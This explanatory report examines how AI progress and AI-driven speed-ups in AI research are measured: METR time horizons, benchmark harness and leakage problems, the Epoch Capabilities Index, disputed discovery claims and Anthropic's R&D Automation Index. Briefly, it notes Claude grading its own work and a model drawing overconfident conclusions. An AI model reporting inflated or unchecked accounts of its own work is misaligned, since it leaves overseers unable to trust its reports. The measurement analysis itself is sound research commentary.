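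Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small, unrepresentative group of people. Kwa agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster, but he thinks it matters more to treat all the tasks consistently. That is a reasonable defence of the trend, as long as METR didn't use stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule that out and has asked METR for the data.

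Kwa defends the horizon as a way of roughly comparing benchmark scores with human performance, and as a measure of how fast models are improving on software and research tasks. He doesn't claim that a long horizon on tidy tasks carries over to messy ones. Witkin goes too far in dismissing the measure altogether, because a rise from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours in three years is far larger than any error METR has found. But his objection holds against anyone who presents a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of an employee's work.

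Horizons seem to be much shorter in real research. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those on actual tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. He notes that METR measures how long tasks take newcomers, and that an expert may work up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would still leave the extrapolated horizons three or four times as long as the actual ones. But success on real tasks is rising. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March.

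METR has begun to test less well-defined tasks. In September 2026, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. METR published its newest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

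The models did worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful evaluation is part of AI research, so these results count against applying the software horizon to research as a whole. But the results come from one point in time, and a 100% failure rate on the evaluation designs doesn't show how close the models came.

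### Why no horizon marks the threshold

There is no agreed horizon at which AI research would count as automated. Kwa asks what a three-year horizon would mean for an AI. It could mean that the AI can replace a person on a three-year project while a manager gives the usual feedback, or that it can do the whole project with no feedback. METR's tasks can't settle which meaning is right because none includes a conversation with a person, though most projects that take people months involve working with others.

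A longer horizon doesn't translate directly into faster research either. Suppose a job takes an engineer four hours, a model succeeds at it half the time, and checking the model's work takes one hour. If the engineer redoes every failed job from scratch, she spends an average of three hours per job, one checking and two redoing, so she works 1.33 times as fast as before. If checking takes two hours, she gains nothing, although the model's horizon is still four hours. If the model succeeds 98% of the time and checking takes one hour, she works about 3.7 times as fast.

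Kwa similarly says that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. He also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take people longer to fix. To convert a horizon into a speed-up, METR would need records of how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its output.

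Some forecasters build a threshold into their models. They argue that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends heavily on how soon and how sharply that happens. According to Kwa, changing the one number that controls it can move the arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing that number.

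A task horizon that keeps rising on trend is weak evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development, because horizons were already doubling every few months when AI contributed little to research. Faster growth doesn't prove it either. The doubling time since 2024 is less than half the long-run figure, yet Anthropic was fairly confident that AI didn't cause the 2025 speed-up. According to The Indian Express, METR later found a doubled pace at Anthropic, using a composite index of benchmark scores rather than task horizons.

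A further acceleration might be more revealing, but METR would need many more long tasks to detect it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written early in 2026, a METR employee guessed that horizons on this kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, and doubted that the evaluation team could build tasks to measure them. Timing three people on a single 167-hour task would take three months of skilled work, and the best models might have doubled their horizons again by the time those people finished.

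## Benchmark records and announced discoveries

Companies announce progress more often with a benchmark record than with a time horizon. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. The score depends partly on which problems the tester used, which harness connected the model to them, how much computing the tester paid for and how many attempts the model had, so a record is less objective than it looks. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had two scores on the same benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%.

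### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is a collection of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. It scores models by how few actions they need compared with the people who completed each level.

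ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores. The difference between them comes from memory. On the Standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

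| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

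The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. Spending more didn't help either, since the most expensive run in the table produced one of the lowest scores.

In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Its comparison table lists that score beside 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that it ran Astra on its own harness, but not that the other two scores came from a different one. TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison with Sol without mentioning the difference in harnesses. The advance is still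 real, because Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, eight times Sol's score and twice that of Opus 5.

OpenAI reasonably objected to the common harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of dropping messages, as it does in its products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

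ARC Prize has a reason to be strict about harnesses. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score mostly reflected the work of the people who built the harness. OpenAI's two settings are not tailored to any game, so this objection hardly applies to them. But the Standard harness is still the better basis for ranking companies, provided it treats their models alike. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

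ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The lower one is for comparing Astra with its rivals, and the higher one shows what Astra can do with the memory OpenAI designed for it.

Scores also depend on the choice of problems. On the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on a set that ARC Prize doesn't publish. Comparing Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% therefore means comparing different games as well as different harnesses.

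Extra attempts raised scores in OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% in one and 68.7% within four. Comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's one-attempt score would inflate Astra's lead from 32 points to 43. If Sol's failures were purely random, four attempts would have brought it to about 96%, so it must fail many of the same tasks every time. In real work, extra attempts are useful only if somebody can tell which one succeeded.

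A company also chooses which scores to put at the top of an announcement. OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and led with three benchmarks on which Astra scored 98% or more. The tables further down show that Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and Opus 5 at 63.1.

ARC Prize called the result a step change but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which many research problems lack, so a model could master the games without being able to choose a worthwhile experiment.

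### Broken tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 problems from the histories of open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and writes a fix. Hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems and removed the faulty ones.

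By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the slowdown. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

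They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests imported a function by a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and 5.1% had other defects.

The 59% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a model had trouble with them, so they were likely to include faulty ones. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500. If none of those 82 could be passed honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the record was already 80.9%. The models may have seemed to stall because the benchmark left little room for higher scores.

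OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning drew on release notes from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the industry's gain over the six months.

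To check more widely for exposure to the problems in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 reproduced one official fix from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave exact details of another fix. GPT-5 could see the answers and could have revealed some of them, so OpenAI had another model check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. The results are good evidence that the training data for all three models included some of the problems. OpenAI did not calculate how much this raised each model's score.

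Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, and both affect some models more than others. For example, a model that has memorised the function name that a faulty test requires can pass it, even when a model that is better at programming fails.

Testing a model on new problems reduces the risk that it saw them in training. OpenAI's announcement reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the model might have learned about the older vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra's score fell to 39.0% on this version, and Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new problems may be harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much the models had memorised, but it does show that a perfect score on the old problems didn't guarantee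 a high score on new ones.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Combining many benchmarks reduces the influence of any one faulty test. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate when progress would sustain itself, borrows its method from school exams. An examiner can compare two pupils who took different exams if enough other pupils took both to show which is harder.

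Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is

> score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises with capability. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI, an earlier relative of the games above, which has a slope of 0.21.

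Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI warns that this scale is arbitrary and that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their field.

The index is less reliable for the most capable models because they score near the maximum on the available tests. Using the ARC-AGI figures above, the formula predicts a score of 95.5% for a model at 160 points and 99.4% for one at 170. That ten-point gap on the index changes the test score by only about four percentage points, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide.

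Because the index puts old and new models on one scale, it can show whether progress has sped up. The paper that introduced the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), proposes using it to detect the rapid acceleration that might follow if AI automated AI research. An analyst plots the best score at each date, fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the second slope by the first. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though it advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

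### Why one strong model can't establish a faster pace

At 15 points a year, the best score rises by 3.75 points in three months. If the pace doubles, it rises by 7.5 points, only 3.75 more. A single unusually good model could add that much without any change in the pace that follows.

| Points gained after | Old pace | One extra jump of 3.75 points, then the old pace | Doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|
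| 3 months | 3.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 11.25 | 15 |
| 12 months | 15 | 18.75 | 30 |

After three months nobody could tell the jump from the doubling. After a year they are more than 11 points apart.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o3 at 147.06, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5, and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.63, with an interval of 142.6 to 147.3. The second interval is 4.7 points wide, more than a doubling would add in three months. Release dates also add noise, because holding a finished model back for three months makes it look 3.75 points worse for its date.

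### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

All of these difficulties came up in April 2026, when Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company had built its own version of Epoch's index, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were internal, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. The new model's score had large error bars because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for it.

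Anthropic split its trend line at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and found that progress after the split was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before it. The range is wide because the later part of the line contains very few models. With the split at Claude Opus 4.6, the only newer model is Mythos Preview, which came out about two months later. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview after four months instead of two, the later slope would have halved, and the ratio of 4.3 would have fallen to about 2.1.

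Some readers still saw a jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated from Anthropic's figures that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months. Anthropic's next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 was only one point above that trend. Because it was less capable than Mythos Preview, its score doesn't show that progress had returned to its earlier pace, but it also doesn't suggest that every new Claude model was now ahead of the trend.

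Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about large language models, thought the excitement was overdone. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he mainly answered people alarmed by METR's time-horizon chart, but he added that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on Epoch's broader index. He relied on a graph by Ramez Naam, who had converted Anthropic's internal scores to Epoch's scale. Those same scores had suggested a jump in the first place, so the two sides weren't using independent measurements.

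Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Naam found Claude Mythos broke the trend for Anthropic's own models but not the industry trend. Claude had gone from well below OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research questioned whether the analysis meant anything.

Suppose a company is 5 points behind the leader, and the leader gains the usual 3.75 points in three months. If the company catches up in that time, it gains 8.75 points, or 2.3 times the usual pace, even though the industry is moving no faster than before. Its own index will therefore show a sharp acceleration, whether it caught up through better ideas, more computing power or research done by AI. Anthropic concluded that research by people explained the gains it could identify.

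Marcus was right that one model on Naam's graph gave no reason to believe the whole industry had accelerated. Epoch AI later found that the industry's best score had risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. But a straight line through two years of models could hide an acceleration in the last few months. Marcus's point also doesn't remove the bend in Anthropic's own line, and a threshold about Anthropic's pace depends on that line. Settling whether Anthropic had accelerated took more models and time. Even with a year of releases, METR's October estimate of a doubling had a wide uncertainty interval.

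Anthropic acknowledged that a different, equally reasonable selection of benchmarks might have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. A model can be far ahead of the trend in one field but close to it overall. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in turning software weaknesses into working attacks.

### Who made the discovery

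Readers of an announced scientific discovery still have to find out what the AI contributed and whether the result is correct, even though no company can train its model on an answer that nobody knows.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). But a research group in Copenhagen said in *The New York Times*' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

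Both accounts can be true, because "helped discover" could mean anything from supplying the central idea to tidying up the analysis. Laboratory work can confirm that an enzyme works as announced, but not who had the idea. Establishing that would require dated records of what the group already knew, what it gave Claude, and what Claude suggested beyond that. Without those records, the announcement is much better evidence that Claude is useful to biologists than that it can do biology by itself.

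In the first weeks that Anthropic staff used Mythos Preview, several said that it had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. Some apparent discoveries were "reliable execution of a human-specified approach". Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

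One of its outside partners ran a cleaner test, using an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution the testers knew. They also knew exactly what the model had been told, so they could credit it with anything else it worked out. Mythos Preview found four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed between several days and a week to find and implement those four. They also reported that Mythos Preview tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. However, the problem was well defined and quick to check, which makes it easier to automate than most research.

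### Checked and unchecked proofs

Correctness is easier to establish in mathematics. At Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a result about gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240. OpenAI said Astra "helped establish" a bound of 186. OpenAI published the proof, so other mathematicians can check it without trusting the company. But the proof alone doesn't show how much of it came from Astra, and OpenAI released only an abridged version of the model's reasoning.

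On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. If a proof passes, its conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions, no matter who or what wrote the proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript says in words, because a logically valid proof may be of a slightly different and much easier theorem.

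The other manuscripts need human referees. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). A long argument can look convincing but fail at one step, and specialists may need months to find the error. Counting all 722 as discoveries therefore mixes computer-checked results with results that perhaps nobody has read closely yet.

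A correct proof may also not be new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he hadn't known about. Finding them was useful as a literature search, but Weil had described it as new mathematics.

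A count of successes doesn't show how often the model fails. If a company announces ten solved problems, it might have tried 20 or 2,000, so its success rate could be 50% or 0.5%. Epoch AI ran AI on open Erdős problems with a fixed budget and reported the failures too, so readers can work out the success rate and the cost of each solution.

Repeating the exercise with a later model would make a fair comparison difficult. The remaining problems will be the harder ones, so a better model could have a lower success rate. If the testers kept the solved problems in the set, the later model might have learned their published solutions in training.

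## Company records that could show AI is speeding up research

Benchmark scores and discoveries are evidence of what a model can do, but a company can have both without its own research getting faster. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that only direct evidence from inside AI companies can show how much AI speeds up AI development. In its R&D Automation Index, the most detailed record of this kind so far, Anthropic found that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026.

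### How Anthropic built its index

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, Anthropic sampled 20% of its staff and drew about 15,000 of their tasks from Slack messages and other internal records for July 2026. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories on several levels, 378 of them at the finest level, and froze the list so that later measurements would cover the same kinds of work. One copy of Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI they used. A separate copy graded the tasks on Epoch AI's six-level scale.

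More than 90% of the work reached at least AL3 (close human direction) and none reached AL5 (no human in the loop), according to Mint. Ghaffary writes that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also collaborates" on about 90% of it. The 90% includes the 26%, so Claude was at AL3 for roughly two-thirds of the work. Anthropic's staff similarly told METR in October that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, according to Infobae.

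Claude was grading work that Claude had done, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in this. Gaps in the records could matter as much as bias. If an engineer spends three hours repairing an agent's work and never mentions it on Slack, the copy of Claude that investigates the task may miss the repair, and the copy that grades the task can't correct that mistake.

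Anthropic compared Claude's grades with those of its staff. Claude and a staff member gave the same grade 59% of the time, while two staff members did so 35% of the time. Grades were within one level of each other 97% of the time.

Claude agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other, which is possible because it can still match one of two people who disagree. If two people grade 100 tasks and agree on 35, Claude can match both of them on those 35 but only one of them on the other 65, so its average rate of agreement can't exceed 67.5%. A rate of 59% is close to that limit and suggests that Claude usually picks a grade that some informed person would also pick. It can't show that the grade is right, because the people disagreed on most tasks.

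The 97% offers limited reassurance because the headline figure depends on a single boundary between two levels. Suppose 15% of the work is really at AL4 and 75% is at AL3. If the grader wrongly moves 12 percentage points of the work from AL3 to AL4 and 1 point from AL4 to AL3, the index will be 26% instead of 15%, even though every mistake is within one level.

The February reading limits how large such an error can be. In this example, the grader promotes 16% of the work at AL3. If half of Anthropic's work had been at AL3 in February, that rate would have produced a reading of about 8%, but the index was below 1%. The grader therefore probably promotes a smaller share of AL3 work than in the example, unless Claude rarely collaborated with staff at that time. This makes the rise since February better supported than the exact level in August.

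### What the 26% depends on

A share of "the work" also depends on how much each category counts. Suppose a laboratory does only three kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Tasks a month | Hours per task | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting failed training jobs | 600 | 10 minutes | AI |
| Building tests for new models | 30 | 16 hours | People |
| Choosing the next experiments | 5 | 40 hours | People |

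AI leads 33% of the work if each category counts equally, 94% if each task counts equally, and 13% if each hour counts equally, because the restarts take only 100 of the 780 hours. None of these weights reflects how much the work matters for progress. The five decisions about experiments could determine whether the other 580 hours were worth spending.

Freezing the list makes the index easier to compare over time, as a fixed basket of goods does for a price index. But the list comes from July 2026, so the February reading measures AI's part in the kinds of work done in July. The list may also include work that exists only because AI is there to do it, such as clean-up jobs that nobody had time for before. If AI leads those jobs, the index will rise even if AI hasn't taken over any work that people used to do.

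The other side effect grows as the July list goes out of date. If Claude eventually led everything on the list, but the staff had moved on to work that nobody was doing in July, the index would be 100% while everybody still worked a full week. Anthropic would have to revise the list from time to time and publish both the old and new versions for a while, as statistical offices do when they change the basket of goods in a price index.

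Along with the index, Anthropic reported that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and that it had analysed more than a billion of their decisions. These numbers are good evidence of heavy use, but they don't show that research is faster, because a laboratory could run 30,000 agents on experiments that nobody needed.

### Records of time, computing, staff and money

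Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of research automation and its effects, and recommend using them together because each has blind spots. Several are records that AI companies already keep, at least in part. The table shows what five of them should look like if AI has sped up research and if it hasn't.

| Record | If AI has sped up research | If it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Hours per finished project fall | Hours move from writing code to checking it, but the total per project stays the same |
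| Computing power by purpose | Agents use more, and the company finishes more projects | Agents use more, but the company finishes no more projects |
| Number of researchers | Results grow faster than staff | Results grow in line with staff |
| Spending on computing and on pay | Spending moves to agents, and the cost of each result falls | Spending moves to computing, but results cost as much as before |
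| Comparisons with and without AI | Teams with AI finish equally good work sooner | Teams with AI take as long, or finish sooner with worse results |

On their own, most of the records in the table look much the same whether or not AI is speeding up research. The company can tell the difference only by comparing them with a count of finished research.

Chan and colleagues suggest using software to classify what is on a researcher's screen, so that a company can see how much time goes into coding, running experiments or reviewing AI's work. They would treat a shift towards directing and checking AI as strong evidence of automation, but such a shift doesn't necessarily mean that research is faster. A researcher who used to spend 15 hours writing the code for a project may now spend 3 hours writing instructions and 12 hours checking the result. Her time records would look very different, but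 the project would take just as long. The software would also miss thinking done away from the screen, and a change in the company's priorities could change how everybody spends their time without any help from AI.

Old time records would be valuable because estimates of the speed-up depend on how researchers worked before AI. In a July note on Anthropic, METR (2026) asked what an eightfold rise in code output would do for a researcher who used to spend half her time coding. One standard economic formula multiplies her research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8, where the exponent is the share of her time she used to spend coding. If that share was only 30%, the multiplier is 8^0.3, or about 1.9. A company that never recorded how its researchers spent their time in 2024 can't easily find out now which share is right.

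METR lists reasons why new code may not be equivalent to old code, and thinks Anthropic's internal data could at least partly resolve these doubts. One reason is that AI may write more lines than a person would for the same job. If it writes twice as many, the eightfold rise in lines of code is only a fourfold rise in work done, and the estimate for the researcher who spent half her time coding falls from 2.8 to 2. Anthropic could check this by having engineers write some features by hand and comparing their length with that of AI-written versions.

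A company's records of computing power are probably more accurate than its time sheets, because computing costs so much that companies plan and track it closely. Chan and colleagues would look for a shift in computing towards agents that work inside the company, especially relative to computing that serves customers, since both grow when the company grows. The share of computing used by these agents can mislead in either direction if models become cheaper to run. Suppose agents go from 2% to 10% of a fixed computing budget, while each unit of computing does five times as much agent work. The agents' share rises fivefold, but their work rises 25-fold. If their share had stayed at 2%, they would still be doing five times as much work.

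Anthropic has disclosed that in one week of July, safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI directed. It didn't release these figures to show whether AI is speeding up research, and one week is too short to establish a trend. The figures also don't break down how much computing power went to agents, experiments or final training runs.

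The number of researchers is easy to count but hard to interpret. If AI could do most of the research, a company might need fewer people, or it might hire more because each person could achieve more. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Helen Toner and colleagues wrote up in 2026, for the idea that AI research may continue to depend on people for one thing, such as setting its direction. Staff numbers could then stay high or grow until shortly before full automation. The count is more useful for calculating output per researcher. If a company's output of finished research doubles while its research staff grows by 60%, output per researcher has risen by only 25%.

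Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking computing's share of all research spending, which should rise as machines replace labour. A company that spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on everything else, mostly pay, has a share of 80%. If it doubles its computing bill to train a larger model, the share rises to 89%. If the price of computing then falls by three-quarters, the share drops to 67%. Both changes can happen without any change in how much of the work AI does. Separating the cost of running agents from the cost of training models removes part of the problem, but the company would still need to show that it got more research for its money.

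Controlled comparisons are the only records in the table that give direct evidence of what would have happened without AI. Chan and colleagues propose giving the same research tasks to people working alone, to AI working alone and to teams of both. Surveys are much cheaper, but in an article on its May survey METR (2026) notes that they have tended to find larger gains than experiments do, and that it is hard to tell how much they overestimate. However, whoever chooses the tasks for an experiment can influence the result, because well-defined tasks favour AI working alone while vague ones favour a team. The difference between the groups also depends on how skilled the people are.

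All of these records could fail to warn of a large speedup in research. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could automate nearly every research task while one task that still needs people limits the overall pace. The records would then show a high level of automation, but progress would be no faster. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically but would hardly change the records.

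### Finding the cause of faster progress

If a company's records show that its models are improving faster, the company still has to find out whether AI is the reason. The most obvious alternative is that its computing power has started to grow faster than before, and faster growth in staff could also explain the change. Steady growth in either can't explain a faster pace. If training computing has always quadrupled each year, for example, it was already contributing the same amount to the old pace.

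A company with good records can roughly calculate how much of its faster progress comes from added compute and hiring. Suppose its models used to gain 14 points a year on a capability index and now gain 27. Each doubling of training compute adds about 3 points, and the company now doubles it three times a year instead of twice. Compute therefore adds 9 points a year instead of 6, which accounts for 3 of the 13 extra points. If faster hiring accounts for another 2, the remaining 8 are unexplained.

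Crediting all 8 points to AI would be wrong, because they could also come from better training data, a new method that people discovered, or a change that helps more on benchmarks than in real work. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling of computing adds 3 points. If each doubling adds 6, computing explains 6 of the extra points, and only 5 remain after subtracting the effect of hiring.

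The effects of computing and ideas are hard to separate because some ideas work better on a larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison by Gundlach and colleagues between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with a budget of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. A company that moved from the smaller budget to the larger one would see the benefit of an old idea quadruple without discovering anything new. It would be wrong to attribute that gain to better research, or to AI improving its research.

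At Anthropic, METR had better records than any outsider before it. According to thezvi, they included the history of improvements in training efficiency, staff numbers, notes on who had contributed which advances, the cost of running agents over time and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR estimated, partly by process of elimination, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think these could explain why it lasted.

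That argument is sensible, since a single breakthrough lifts one generation of models and the old pace then returns. But a company can have several breakthroughs in a row, and it can keep expanding a new training method for more than a year. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so AI would have been the main cause for less than a year. METR's confidence that computing wasn't responsible applies only to growth in training computing, and extra machines for experiments could also help researchers get results sooner, with or without AI.

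Comparing Anthropic with other companies might help separate the causes of its acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate falls from about 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore come from catching up with its rivals. But those rivals also use AI heavily, so the comparison can't show how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

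METR says that much of the evidence it couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to combine it. So even full access to ordinary records may not be enough to show whether AI caused a speedup. To find out, a company would have to deliberately vary its use of AI and measure the effect.

### A trial inside a laboratory

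A useful trial would randomly assign different levels of AI access to whole research projects, from an approved question to a result that colleagues can build on.

The company could compare three levels of AI access: its best internal model, the best model from a year earlier, and no AI agents. In METR's second trial of developers, many withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Far fewer would refuse to use last year's model. Comparing that model with the current best would also show how much faster research goes when the model gets better, which matters for self-improvement.

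Before the draw that assigns levels of AI, each team would register its project and commit to whichever level it got. It would also write down what counts as success and how long the work should take. The company would fix the main measure in advance, such as working days until the result passes review by colleagues who don't know which level of AI the team had. Every project would get the same total computing budget, including the cost of its agents. Otherwise a team with AI might finish sooner only because it used more computing.

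The number of projects needed depends on how much their lengths vary. Suppose about two-thirds of projects take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as a typical one, which corresponds to a standard deviation *σ* of 0.8 in the logarithm of the duration. For an 80% chance of detecting a speed-up of *r* at the usual 5% significance level, a common rule of thumb is

> projects in each group ≈ 16 × *σ*² / (ln *r*)²

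| True speed-up | Projects in each group |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 22 |
| 1.5 times | 63 |
| 1.2 times | 309 |

A large laboratory could easily test a claim that AI doubles the speed of research projects, because it could find 22 projects of a few weeks each for each group in the trial. A modest effect would take far more work to detect, so a small trial that finds no speedup would be good evidence against a doubling but almost no evidence against a 20% gain.

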